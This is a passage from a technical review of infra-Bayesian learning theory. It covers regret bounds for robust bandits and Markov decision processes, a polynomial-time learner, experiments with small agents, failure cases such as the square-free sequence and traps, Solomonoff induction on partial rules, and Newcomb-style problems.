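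In the disc example, the equation defines a vertical line. If the line is at distance *d* from the centre, the sine is √(1 − *d*²). The distance is never more than 0.8, so *S* is 0.6. A line at distance 0.995 would be nearly tangent to the disc, with a sine of about 0.1. The part inside the disc would extend about 0.1 above and below its midpoint, and moving the line outwards by 0.005 would shrink that part to a single point. Small errors in the learner's estimate of such a line therefore cause large errors in its estimate of what Murphy can do.

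Kosoy also proved lower bounds on regret, which apply to every possible learner. Ordinary linear bandits, in which each option's average reward is a linear function of unknown parameters, are a special case of this setting. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already shown in 2008 that regret in these bandits must grow at least in proportion to *Z*√*T*. *R* can't be dropped from the bound, because in another family of problems regret grows in proportion to *T* if *R* is about *T*^(3/2).

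The lower bound for *S* limits the theory more. Kosoy built a family of problems in which the options form a sphere in *D*-dimensional space and *S* can be as small as about 1/*T*. Regret is then at least a constant times *T*^((*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1)), which is *T*^0.8 for *D* = 11 and approaches *T* as *D* rises. As *S* approaches zero, the laws in this family turn into inequalities that each confine the average outcome to one side of a plane.

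This matters because some of the most natural laws are inequalities, such as "the chance of payment is between 0.4 and 0.9". Exp3 can handle this law if there are only a few options. With infinitely many options, Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover such laws directly, and the lower bound shows that no equally general theorem could give them a fixed rate below *T*.

Regret can also grow much more slowly than √*T*. Suppose the agent follows a false law that looks at least as good as the true one, and this leads it to a poor option. The *gap* is the smallest distance there can be, in such a case, between the average outcomes that the two laws allow for that option. If the gap is positive, Murphy can't produce an average that fits both laws, so the mistake exposes itself. In the disc example the gap is 0.6 if θ can only be 0.3 or −0.3, but it vanishes if θ can be arbitrarily close to zero. With a positive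 gap *g*, IUCB's regret is at most about

*R*² × *Z*⁴ × *W*^(5/3) × ln *T* / (*S*²*g*).

The natural logarithm of a million is about 14 and its square root is 1,000, but the other factors here are much larger than in the general bound.

The gap theorem also adds to earlier work on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Brendan O'Donoghue, Tor Lattimore and Ian Osband, working outside the infra-Bayesian programme, studied repeated games in which a player doesn't know the payoffs but sees the opponent's moves. They proved a bound of about √*T* on the same kind of regret that Kosoy uses. Their games are a special case of robust bandits, so Kosoy's theorem gives logarithmic regret for the games with a positive gap.

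### A general measure of difficulty

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) looked for a measure of difficulty that would apply to laws of any form. They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary environments. The paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory, so it has passed review by specialists outside the programme.

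The coefficient rests on the idea that a good action should either earn well or teach the agent something. Suppose an agent has an estimate of its environment and picks its next action at random, with probabilities *p*. Some environments in its hypothesis class would produce almost the same observations as the estimate predicts, so acting on *p* wouldn't expose them. The coefficient is the most that the agent could lose in one of these lookalikes, if it chooses *p* as well as possible:

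dec(ε) = the minimum over *p* of the maximum over *M* of [the best expected reward in *M* − the expected reward of *p* in *M*],

where *M* ranges over the environments whose predictions differ from the estimate's by at most ε, on average over actions drawn from *p*. If the coefficient is small, the agent always has a way of acting that is either nearly optimal or informative.

Laws require a different definition of a lookalike. If a law's credal set contains every distribution that the estimate allows, the law could have produced anything the estimate predicts, even if it also allows much else. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure distance in one direction only, from each distribution that the estimate allows to the nearest one that the law allows. They also compare the law's guarantee with the reward that the estimate predicts for *p*, because Murphy needn't choose the worst outcome the law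 allows. Finally, they soften the cut-off, so that a law at twice the permitted squared distance can still count at half weight. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

Their main theorem bounds regret by

2*T* × dec(ε) + α + 2*T*δ, with ε = √(β/*T*).

Here β limits the total squared error of the agent's estimates, α limits how much they overstate its rewards in total, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. For ordinary environments, α needs no separate treatment because accurate estimates can't overstate rewards by much, but for laws they can. Suppose that under the true law, an option's average reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, its prediction is consistent with the law but 0.1 too high every time.

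Appel and Kosoy keep both quantities small with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor that makes money if the law is true and the market's predictions stray from it. A pessimistic bettor makes money if the market overstates rewards. In every round, the estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can profit reliably, because it would eventually hold more money than the market contains. So the predictions can't keep straying from a true law or overstating rewards.

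The idea comes partly from logical induction, also called Garrabrant induction, but the new estimator has explicit error bounds at every stage. For a finite class of N laws, its total squared error is at most ln(2N/δ), regardless of the number of rounds. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12.

The lower bound that Appel and Kosoy proved is weaker than the one for ordinary environments, and it doesn't meet their upper bound. If we leave aside the estimation errors, the two compare as follows:

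| The coefficient shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | *T*^(3/4) | *T*^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | *T*^(5/6) | *T*^(3/4) |

The results still settle the coarser question of whether any learner can keep regret below a fixed power of *T* with exponent less than 1. No learner can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, but some learner can if it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists.

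For robust linear bandits, the theorem reduces the factor *Z*² in Kosoy's bound to *Z*, which matches the lower bound's dependence on *Z*. Appel and Kosoy also applied the theorem to robust Markov decision processes, where each state and action has a credal set of next states and rewards. This model came from outside the programme. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published early work on planning in this model when the sets are known.

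In 2020, Yi Tian and colleagues proved the best earlier bound for learning such a process, as part of work on learning among several agents. They showed that over *T* episodes of *H* steps each, with *s* states and *a* actions, regret is at most about *H*² × (*sa*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). They also showed that regret relative to the best actions in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, which supports the infra-Bayesian choice of a less demanding benchmark.

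Appel and Kosoy's bound for the same problem is about *H* × √(*s*³*aT*). It grows more slowly with *T* than the earlier bound, but faster with the number of states. One factor of *H* in the earlier bound comes only from a different limit on total rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is better once *T* exceeds *s*⁷*a*, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match its dependence on *T*.

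### Predicting what is possible

A learner can have low regret without learning the true law. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies a prediction task that is more demanding in this respect. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for every input. In a Python file, for example, "2=" must be followed by another equals sign, but many symbols could follow "2==". The learner also predicts a set. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the set omits the label that appears, and an underconfidence mistake if the set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

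In the classical version of this task, where each input has a single correct label, either the learner can keep its total mistakes below a fixed number forever or an adversary can force a mistake in every round, depending on the hypothesis class. Kosoy proved that allowing sets of labels adds exactly one more possibility, in which the unavoidable number of mistakes grows like √*T*, up to logarithmic factors.

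A class with a single secret input shows where the square root comes from. Every input can have the label 0 or 1, except the secret input, which always has the label 1. If the learner predicts "0 or 1" at the secret input, it makes an underconfidence mistake without noticing, because the 1 it sees was among its predictions. It can limit these mistakes by predicting "0 or 1" the first *m* times it meets an input, then switching to "1" if it has seen no 0 there. It then makes at most *m* mistakes at the secret input and at most one at any other input, when a 0 appears after the switch. The adversary needs more than *m* rounds to cause each mistake of the second kind, so the total over *T* rounds is at most *m* + *T*/*m*. This is smallest when *m* is √*T*, which gives a bound of 2√*T* mistakes.

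This resembles apple tasting, in which a learner makes one of two predictions and finds out whether it was right only if it made a particular one, as someone learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Other researchers had already found the same three growth rates for apple tasting. Kosoy showed how to translate any apple-tasting class into an ambiguous one with the same worst-case number of mistakes. This is some evidence that the new definitions capture something learning theorists already had reason to study.

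The results assume that the true hypothesis is in the class, and Kosoy reports that the classical methods for removing this assumption don't seem to work here.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Neither IUCB nor Appel and Kosoy's algorithm comes with a limit on the computation needed to pick an action. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) address this in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, where they call a learner efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in *T* and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that length times *T* raised to a fixed power below 1. If regret only had to grow more slowly than *T*, a slow learner could qualify by putting off its long calculations until *T* was so large that even a running time exponential in the description length counted as polynomial in *T*.

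In their *linear robust bandits*, the options and the outcomes each form a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and the reward is a linear function of both. The law says that the average outcome *y* for option *x* satisfies

*Cy* + *Bx* + *d* = 0,

where the matrices *C* and *B* and the vector *d* are unknown. The disc example has this form, with an average horizontal position of θ + 0.3*x*. The laws must also satisfy a *transversality* condition, which is a lower limit on the sine described earlier. For every point that satisfies the equations but lies outside the ball of outcomes, the distance to the ball must be at least *S* times the distance to the nearest outcome that the law allows. This keeps the solutions of the equations from running almost along the surface of the ball.

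The learner combines the option and the outcome into one vector, *w* = (1, *x*, *y*). Under the law, the average of *w* lies in a particular flat subspace through the origin. If outcomes had no noise, the learner could collect these vectors and add a dimension to its estimate of the subspace whenever a new vector fell outside it. Murphy might keep every outcome in a smaller subspace, so that the learner never discovered the whole of the true one, but this would do no harm because the learner doesn't need to know about directions that Murphy never uses. With noise, a single vector can't establish a new dimension, so the learner represents its knowledge as an ellipsoid that grows as evidence comes in.

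Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simple version that plays in blocks of *n* rounds. The ellipsoid is the set of vectors *w* for which *w*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*w* ≤ 1, and the matrix *V* starts out so that this is a ball of radius 1/√*n*. Each block has three steps:

1. For each option *x*, consider the outcomes *y* for which (1, *x*, *y*) lies in the ellipsoid. If some option has none, choose it in order to learn about it. Otherwise, choose the option with the best worst case over these outcomes.
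2. Play the chosen option for *n* rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the vector *w̄* for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, replace *V* with *V* + *w̄w̄*ᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid in that direction. Otherwise, leave it alone.

Each stretch at least doubles the determinant of *V*, so the number of stretches grows like the logarithm of *n*. The average of *n* noisy outcomes is off by about 1/√*n*, and the ellipsoid stays within about that distance of the true subspace. If a block ends without a stretch, its average outcome was among those the learner had allowed for, so the reward per round is at most about 1/√*n* below the true law's guarantee. The few blocks that end with a stretch can each lose up to *n* times the range of rewards. Total regret is therefore about *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is smallest when *n* is about *T*^(2/3), which makes the regret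 about *T*^(2/3) too. For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds.

Choosing the option is the difficult computation, because the learner has to maximise over options a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation. The problem still isn't convex, but it has a quadratic objective and a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints. Daniel Bienstock showed in 2016 how to solve such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time.

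The simple version wastes rounds because it finishes a block even when the outcomes are obviously far from what it expected. The improved learner has no fixed block length. It also considers every outcome in the ball, with a penalty for those that don't fit the ellipsoid, and picks the option *x* that maximises

the minimum over *y* of [reward(*x*, *y*) + λ × *w*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*w*], where *w* = (1, *x*, *y*).

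After *n* rounds of a block, the regret so far is at most about λ × *n* × *w̄*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*w̄* + *n*/λ. The learner can calculate the first term from what it has seen, and it ends the block as soon as *n* × *w̄*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*w̄* reaches 1. A block therefore ends within a few rounds if the average is surprising and continues otherwise. Each block adds about λ to the regret, plus 1/λ per round, and the number of blocks grows logarithmically with *T*. If λ is about √*T*, total regret is about √*T*, again ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

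Kosoy and Pathak proved the *T*^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √*T* after they gave it their accumulated notes.

No learner can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of linear robust bandits. The lower bound from Dani, Hayes and Kakade therefore applies, and regret must grow at least in proportion to √*T*.

This efficient case is narrow. Kosoy and Pathak proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for any of them would give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. For example, the problem becomes hard if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious restriction because the theory uses a simplex to represent a finite list of possible outcomes, such as which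 of five symptoms a patient reports. The problem also becomes hard if the law's equations may contain products of the option, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

The difficulty of the problem also depends on the shape of the set of options. Exp3 solves the problem efficiently on a simplex, where the learner only needs to consider the corners, but the problem is NP-hard on a general polytope, a solid with flat faces. A polytope can have a short description but a vast number of corners. For example, a 50-dimensional cube has 100 faces and more than 10^15 corners.

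In all these hard cases, even an agent that knew the true law couldn't efficiently find the option with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which this planning problem is easy but learning is still hard.

### Experiments with small agents

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, a group largely separate from the theorists, reported the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent stores a finite set of measures with offsets, updates them by the infra-Bayesian rule and picks the policy with the best worst case. As a check, they gave it a single measure with the same prior as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically on four bandits with two options each.

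Aryal and colleagues then tested agents on a bandit problem in which one option pays 1 coin with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second option, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 coins a round. In expectation, it earns at most 0.3 coins a round less than an agent that knows the probabilities, while an agent that always picks the first option can earn 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents they tested were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick the second option.

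Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take only the first of two boxes or both, and a predictor has filled the first box only if it expects the agent to leave the second. If the first box holds $10 when filled and the second holds $1, taking only the first is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The infra-Bayesian agent made the better choice at every accuracy tested, but it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so the test did not involve learning.

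The most informative test involved a trap. One option pays 1 coin with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also has some chance of costing 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world, whereas the Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that they are in one. The table shows results for the infra-Bayesian agent and for Bayesian agents that always pick the option with the highest expected reward.

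| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The better option pays 0.4 coins more per round there, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 rounds of choosing the worse option. The title's claim about worst-case robustness is fair, but that robustness comes with much higher regret when the danger is rare.

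All of these environments are tiny, with two options and no memory, and the agent considers only a few hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They didn't implement IUCB or the polynomial-time learner, so the √*T* bounds remain untested in practice.

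## How far do those guarantees reach beyond the agent's hypotheses?

The learnability theorems guarantee a minimum reward to a patient agent whose environment obeys one of the agent's laws. The original aim of infra-Bayesianism was broader: sensible behaviour in a world the agent can't fully model. How far the theorems fall short of that aim depends on how much the agent's laws leave out, and on which mistakes the agent can make while still receiving the guaranteed reward.

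### The square-free sequence

A learner that considers only bandits can have tiny regret on all of them and still choose the bad action forever when the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Adding environments with finitely many hidden states to the class removes this failure, because a two-state machine produces the alternation. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a sequence on which the wider class fails too, in which the observation is bad at every square-free position and good at all the others. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10 are square-free but 4, 8, 9 and 12 are not.

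Any machine with finitely many states gives a long stretch of the square-free sequence almost no chance of appearing. A policy can therefore take the bad action for as long as the observations match that sequence and still have tiny regret under every hypothesis in the class. In an environment that does follow the sequence, the agent takes the bad action forever. Matolcsi notes that a random trigger would be harmless, since the agent would almost certainly never come across it. But the square-free numbers follow a simple rule, so a real environment might well produce them.

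An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this failure without having the sequence among its hypotheses. It needs only a partial law, under which every observation at a position divisible by 4 or 9 is good and Murphy chooses the rest. To see why, suppose that a bad observation costs 3 and a bad action costs 1. About 61% of whole numbers are square-free, and two-thirds are divisible by neither 4 nor 9. A policy with the square-free failure then has these average losses per turn:

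| What Murphy does | Loss if Murphy is unconstrained | Loss under the partial law |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every observation he can bad | 3 | 2 |
| Produces the square-free sequence | 2.82 | 2.82 |

An unconstrained Murphy does more harm by making every observation bad than by tricking the agent. The failure therefore doesn't worsen the agent's worst case, and a policy with low regret can still fail this way. Under the partial law, though, tricking the agent is Murphy's best move. The agent then loses 2.82 a turn, while an agent that always takes the good action never loses more than 2. The failure adds about 0.82 a turn to regret, however patient the agent is, so a policy that learns a class containing this law can't fail this way.

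The square-free observations alone account for a loss of 1.82 a turn, and the guarantee allows a loss of 2, so the agent could still take the bad action on about 18% of turns. If it also learns a law that makes every multiple of 25 good, that figure drops to about 10%.

### More good luck than the laws allow

The 18% comes from a general weakness in regret bounds, which limit the agent's total loss but not its individual choices. Whenever events go better than the worst case under a law, the agent can waste the difference on bad choices and still satisfy the bound.

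Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. On a rainy day when it has stubbed its toe, the agent keeps away from the stove. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If this luck helps the agent more than a burn would hurt it, Murphy would never have allowed the luck just to get the agent burned. Touching the stove then doesn't worsen the agent's worst case, so a low-regret policy may do it.

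In the comments on Matolcsi's analysis, Kosoy agreed that the regret bound permits this behaviour but doubted that a natural algorithm would show it. An algorithm like IUCB picks a law that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for that law. It would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile.

Kosoy also tried to state a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that is still optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. But an environment can obey two laws at once, one stricter than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it may have to keep touching it occasionally. Matolcsi accepts that agents must explore, but finds it strange that a change in the weather should cancel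 a guarantee about stoves. Both points seem right, since Kosoy's is about what algorithms would do and Matolcsi's is about what anyone has proved. Closing the gap would require an assumption that rules out hidden benefits, and a proof that a particular algorithm rarely takes an action that has repeatedly turned out badly, even during a run of unexplained luck.

One proposed repair is to add laws about average loss, such as "the stove always burns, and everything else costs at most 0.3 a turn on average". With a law like this for each of many averages, the agent could account for good luck without knowing its cause. But it isn't clear what period the average should cover:

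- **A fixed period.** A law might require at least ten good observations in every hundred. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations eventually breaks every such law.
- **The infinite future.** A law about the average over all time doesn't constrain any finite period, so Murphy can delay the good observations until they hardly matter to the agent.
- **The agent's lifetime.** Such a law has to mention γ, the number that measures the agent's patience. Learnability requires low regret under a fixed law as γ approaches 1, so the law can't change with γ.

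Matolcsi shows what could go wrong if laws could depend on γ. Rewards matter to the agent for roughly 1/(1 − γ) turns, or 1,000 turns if γ is 0.999. Suppose that under one law, a stove burns the agent for half that time and then starts turning things to gold. The agent can test this law only by getting burned for all those turns, but if it refuses, it might miss the gold. Greater patience doesn't help, because the test gets longer in proportion. If the gold came after a fixed 500 burns, a patient enough agent could test the law and still have most of its time left. The example shows that a theory can't admit every law that depends on γ, though it doesn't prove that a class containing only average-loss laws would be unlearnable.

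The other way to reduce unexplained luck is to find better laws. This needs a theorem about a learnable class of laws, small enough for a real agent to use, and a broad family of environments. The theorem would show that for every environment in the family, some law in the class guarantees nearly as much reward as the best policy could earn there. Matolcsi doubts that anyone will prove a meaningful theorem of this kind, because so much depends on which environments count as realistic. Kosoy is more hopeful, partly because deep learning's simple algorithms work in many different domains, which suggests that some rich but manageable prior exists.

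A law might also be nearly true, for example if every fourth observation is good except for one in a thousand. The usual approach to such cases is *agnostic* learning, which allows extra regret in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the learner's closest hypothesis. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy shows how to use the more general infradistributions to turn each ordinary hypothesis into a law with this allowance built in. This translates agnostic learning into infra-Bayesian terms but does not prove the regret bounds. Kosoy and Pathak report that in reinforcement learning such bounds exist only for very simple problems.

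### Promises in Morse code

The examples so far have used policies that merely have low regret. The best policy for a given prior can also go wrong if the agent suspects that its actions affect what it sees.

Suppose the agent's actions have no effect on its observations, so it should always take the good action. It experiments for a while and finds no connection. Then the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of good observations if the agent takes the bad action until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the promised observations don't come. A new message says the last one was a lie and makes a bigger promise.

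Whether the agent keeps falling for this depends on its prior. Matolcsi constructs one that gives a fairly high probability, for each possible date, to the hypothesis that the messages promising a reward on that date are true. Every other hypothesis makes Morse code extremely unlikely. Each broken promise refutes only one hypothesis, and the next message points to another. The agent therefore complies for a substantial part of its life, until the promised rewards are too far away to matter. The hypothesis class is learnable, since each promise concerns a limited period and no mistake is permanent, but it doesn't include the environment where the promises keep being broken.

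Laws don't solve this problem. If Murphy were free to choose the observations, he would make them all bad instead of spelling out messages. The agent therefore takes the messages as evidence for a law that forces Murphy to make and keep promises.

The prior in this example is contrived. A prior based on simplicity should give similar weight to the hypothesis that following the messages brings the reward and the hypothesis that doing the opposite does. Nobody has shown that this is enough to protect an agent that chooses actions, although there are results for the easier task of prediction.

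### Solomonoff induction on a similar test

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction. To predict the next bit of a sequence, Solomonoff induction compares the total weight of the programs that output 0 next with that of the programs that output 1, giving shorter programs more weight. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether it could learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. Their main example is the copying rule that Kosoy later used for incomplete models. The odd bits in this example may form a sequence that no program could generate.

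The answer depends on whether the predictor rescales its probabilities of 0 and 1 to add up to 1. They add up to less than 1 at first because some programs stop or get stuck before producing another bit. With rescaling, the predictor's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 wherever a computable rule fixes that bit. Without it, there are sequences of repeated bits on which the probability does not approach 1.

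The proof for the rescaled version takes each program that breaks the rule and cuts it off at its first mistake, which gives a program that outputs a finite string and stops. Such programs carry a shrinking share of the total weight as the sequence gets longer. This last step relied on an unpublished result that other mathematicians had shared privately.

Lattimore and colleagues asked how fast the errors shrink, and suggested that their sum might be at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, disproved this by showing that for some rules the sum of the errors has no fixed bound. The sum of their squares is bounded, which also gives a public proof that the errors go to zero.

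That limit grows exponentially with the length of the program. For a 20-bit program, it includes a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion. Bauwens and Kuznetsov found a much lower limit for classification, where a rule labels each input and the inputs are arbitrary. If the rule's program runs within a fixed time bound, the limit grows only a little faster than the cube of the program's length, which is 8,000 for a 20-bit program.

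Another question from 2011 was about rules that involve chance. Suppose each even bit is 1 with probability 2/3 and the odd bits are again arbitrary. Nobody has proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction learns to assign probability 2/3 to a 1 at each even bit.

Kusum (2026) proved this for a related predictor in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, which lets equally powerful agents model each other. The theorem also covers looser rules, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9", which are a simple kind of credal set. If such a rule is computable and holds, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1. For a rule with a 100-bit description, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, plus a constant that doesn't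 depend on the rule.

Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself, which moves every forecast outside the range to the nearest permitted value. A program with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the corrected copy is one of the predictor's own hypotheses. The copy has a short description if the rule does, which limits how far the predictor can fall behind it in total. The argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction because no ordinary program can compute its forecasts, so the corrected copy may not be among its hypotheses.

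These results weaken one argument for infra-Bayesianism, because a predictor with a rich enough simplicity prior and unlimited computing power can learn partial rules even when each of its hypotheses is complete. The argument for partial hypotheses is stronger when computing power is limited or the agent has to act. The missing theorem for action would show that the best policy for a simplicity prior over environments without permanent mistakes rarely takes a plainly worse action when its actions don't affect the observations. Matolcsi was unsure whether this is true, because the hope of a large future reward might tempt an agent, which can't happen to a predictor.

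### Mistakes that can't be undone

The standard example of a *trap*, an action with permanent consequences, is a choice between two doors, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell. Suppose heaven gives a reward of 1 per turn and hell gives 0. If the agent picks the left door with probability *p*, its regret is 1 − *p* when heaven is on the left and *p* when heaven is on the right. These add up to 1, so its regret is at least 1/2 in at least one of the two environments.

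Patience doesn't help here. An agent with γ = 0.9999 can waste its first 100 turns and lose only about 1% of its possible reward, but it can't find out which door is which before it chooses. Infra-Bayesian learners have the same problem, because each of the two environments is also a law that leaves Murphy no choice. The theorems about environments with states avoid traps by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which is a strong assumption about the real world, where agents can die.

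An agent with a prior can still make a sensible choice, such as picking the left door if it is 90% confident that heaven is there. But its regret in the other environment will be as large as possible, so learnability is the wrong test of whether it chose well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the possibility of traps also makes it intractable to find the best policy for a prior, even with a few simple hypotheses that each have few states. A satisfactory theorem would need a benchmark that some agent can meet, such as the expected reward of an agent with the same prior and unlimited computing power. It would also have to give an efficient algorithm that comes close to this benchmark for a useful class of environments.

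### Metacognitive agents and compositional learning

To handle traps, Kosoy proposes a *metacognitive agent*, which can run programs and observe their output as well as act in the outside world. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can learn about computation by trial and error. It can then use what it learns to plan more carefully in a world where some mistakes are permanent. This addresses the computational problem, but an agent choosing between the two doors still has to rely on its prior.

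Logical induction also learns about computations, but Kosoy considers it insufficient here. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run. It also concerns only beliefs, while Kosoy wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals.

The 2023 agenda also lists narrower problems in infra-Bayesian learning. Two are extending the bandit results to environments with states and working out how much computation robust bandits need. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust Markov decision processes and Kosoy and Pathak's polynomial-time learner have since partly solved these.

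A larger problem is to find a prior that is rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough to compute with. A world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has 10^20 states, so an agent can't learn about each state separately. Kosoy hopes to find a *compositional* language, which describes a complicated world as a combination of simpler parts. Kosoy's proposal to fund a third researcher, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists this as one of the group's three main areas of work, along with metacognitive agents and interactions between several agents.

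One candidate language builds environments out of parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. An agent that knows such an environment can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description. In 2023, Kosoy still listed as future work an infra-Bayesian version of the language and regret bounds for agents that have to learn the environment. Solving the larger problem would require proving that some language can describe realistic environments briefly and that an efficient learner has low regret in all of them, at least when there are no traps.

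## Does infra-Bayesianism handle predictors and agents that are part of the world?

In the learning theorems, the agent is still outside its environment, so the theorems don't by themselves answer MIRI's original questions about agents that are part of the world and that other programs can predict. Infra-Bayesian researchers now have a theorem about predictors. For agents that are part of the world, they have a detailed definition and some proofs about it, but no guarantee of how well such an agent would perform.

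### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for predictors. A clear box holds $1, and an opaque box holds either $100 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor called Omega is never wrong. It has already put $100 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the player would take only that box.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in place, and the clear box adds $1 whatever Omega did. Evidential decision theory compares the results expected given each action, so it recommends taking one box. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that such problems are inherently nonrealizable because the player can't simulate Omega.

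If the game repeats, an ordinary reinforcement learner soon finds that it gets $100 when it takes one box and $1 when it takes both. The problem is harder when a payoff depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise. In *counterfactual mugging*, Omega flips a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the player would have paid after heads. A player who would pay gains $4,950 a round on average, and one who would refuse gains nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying loses $100 and brings nothing in return, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing.

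### The Nirvana construction

Omega responds to the agent's whole policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to its actions. Kosoy and Appel replace Omega's environment with several ordinary ones, each with a different prediction built in, and let Murphy choose among them. To stop him from choosing a false prediction, they add a rule that the agent goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the prediction. Murphy therefore avoids any environment where this could happen.

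*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* works through the example with $1 and $100:

| Agent's choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $100 | Nirvana | $100 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The maximin rule therefore picks one box. Without Nirvana, taking one box would pay $100 or $0, and taking both would pay $101 or $1. The worst case would be $0 for one box and $1 for both, so the agent would take both.

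A newer version, in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, doesn't need infinite rewards. If the agent contradicts the prediction, that branch ends and adds nothing to the agent's expected loss. The probabilities of the remaining branches can then add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. Murphy tries to maximize the expected loss, so contradictions still work against him.

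The same construction makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. If its policy is to pay, a prediction that it will refuse leads to a contradiction whenever the coin lands heads. So Murphy does better by predicting correctly, and the agent gets $4,950 on average.

The infra-Bayesian agent also does better than evidential decision theory in XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites that would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because owners who get the letter and pay turn out to have no termites, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites. An owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, while one who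 would refuse, as the infra-Bayesian agent does, loses $10,000.

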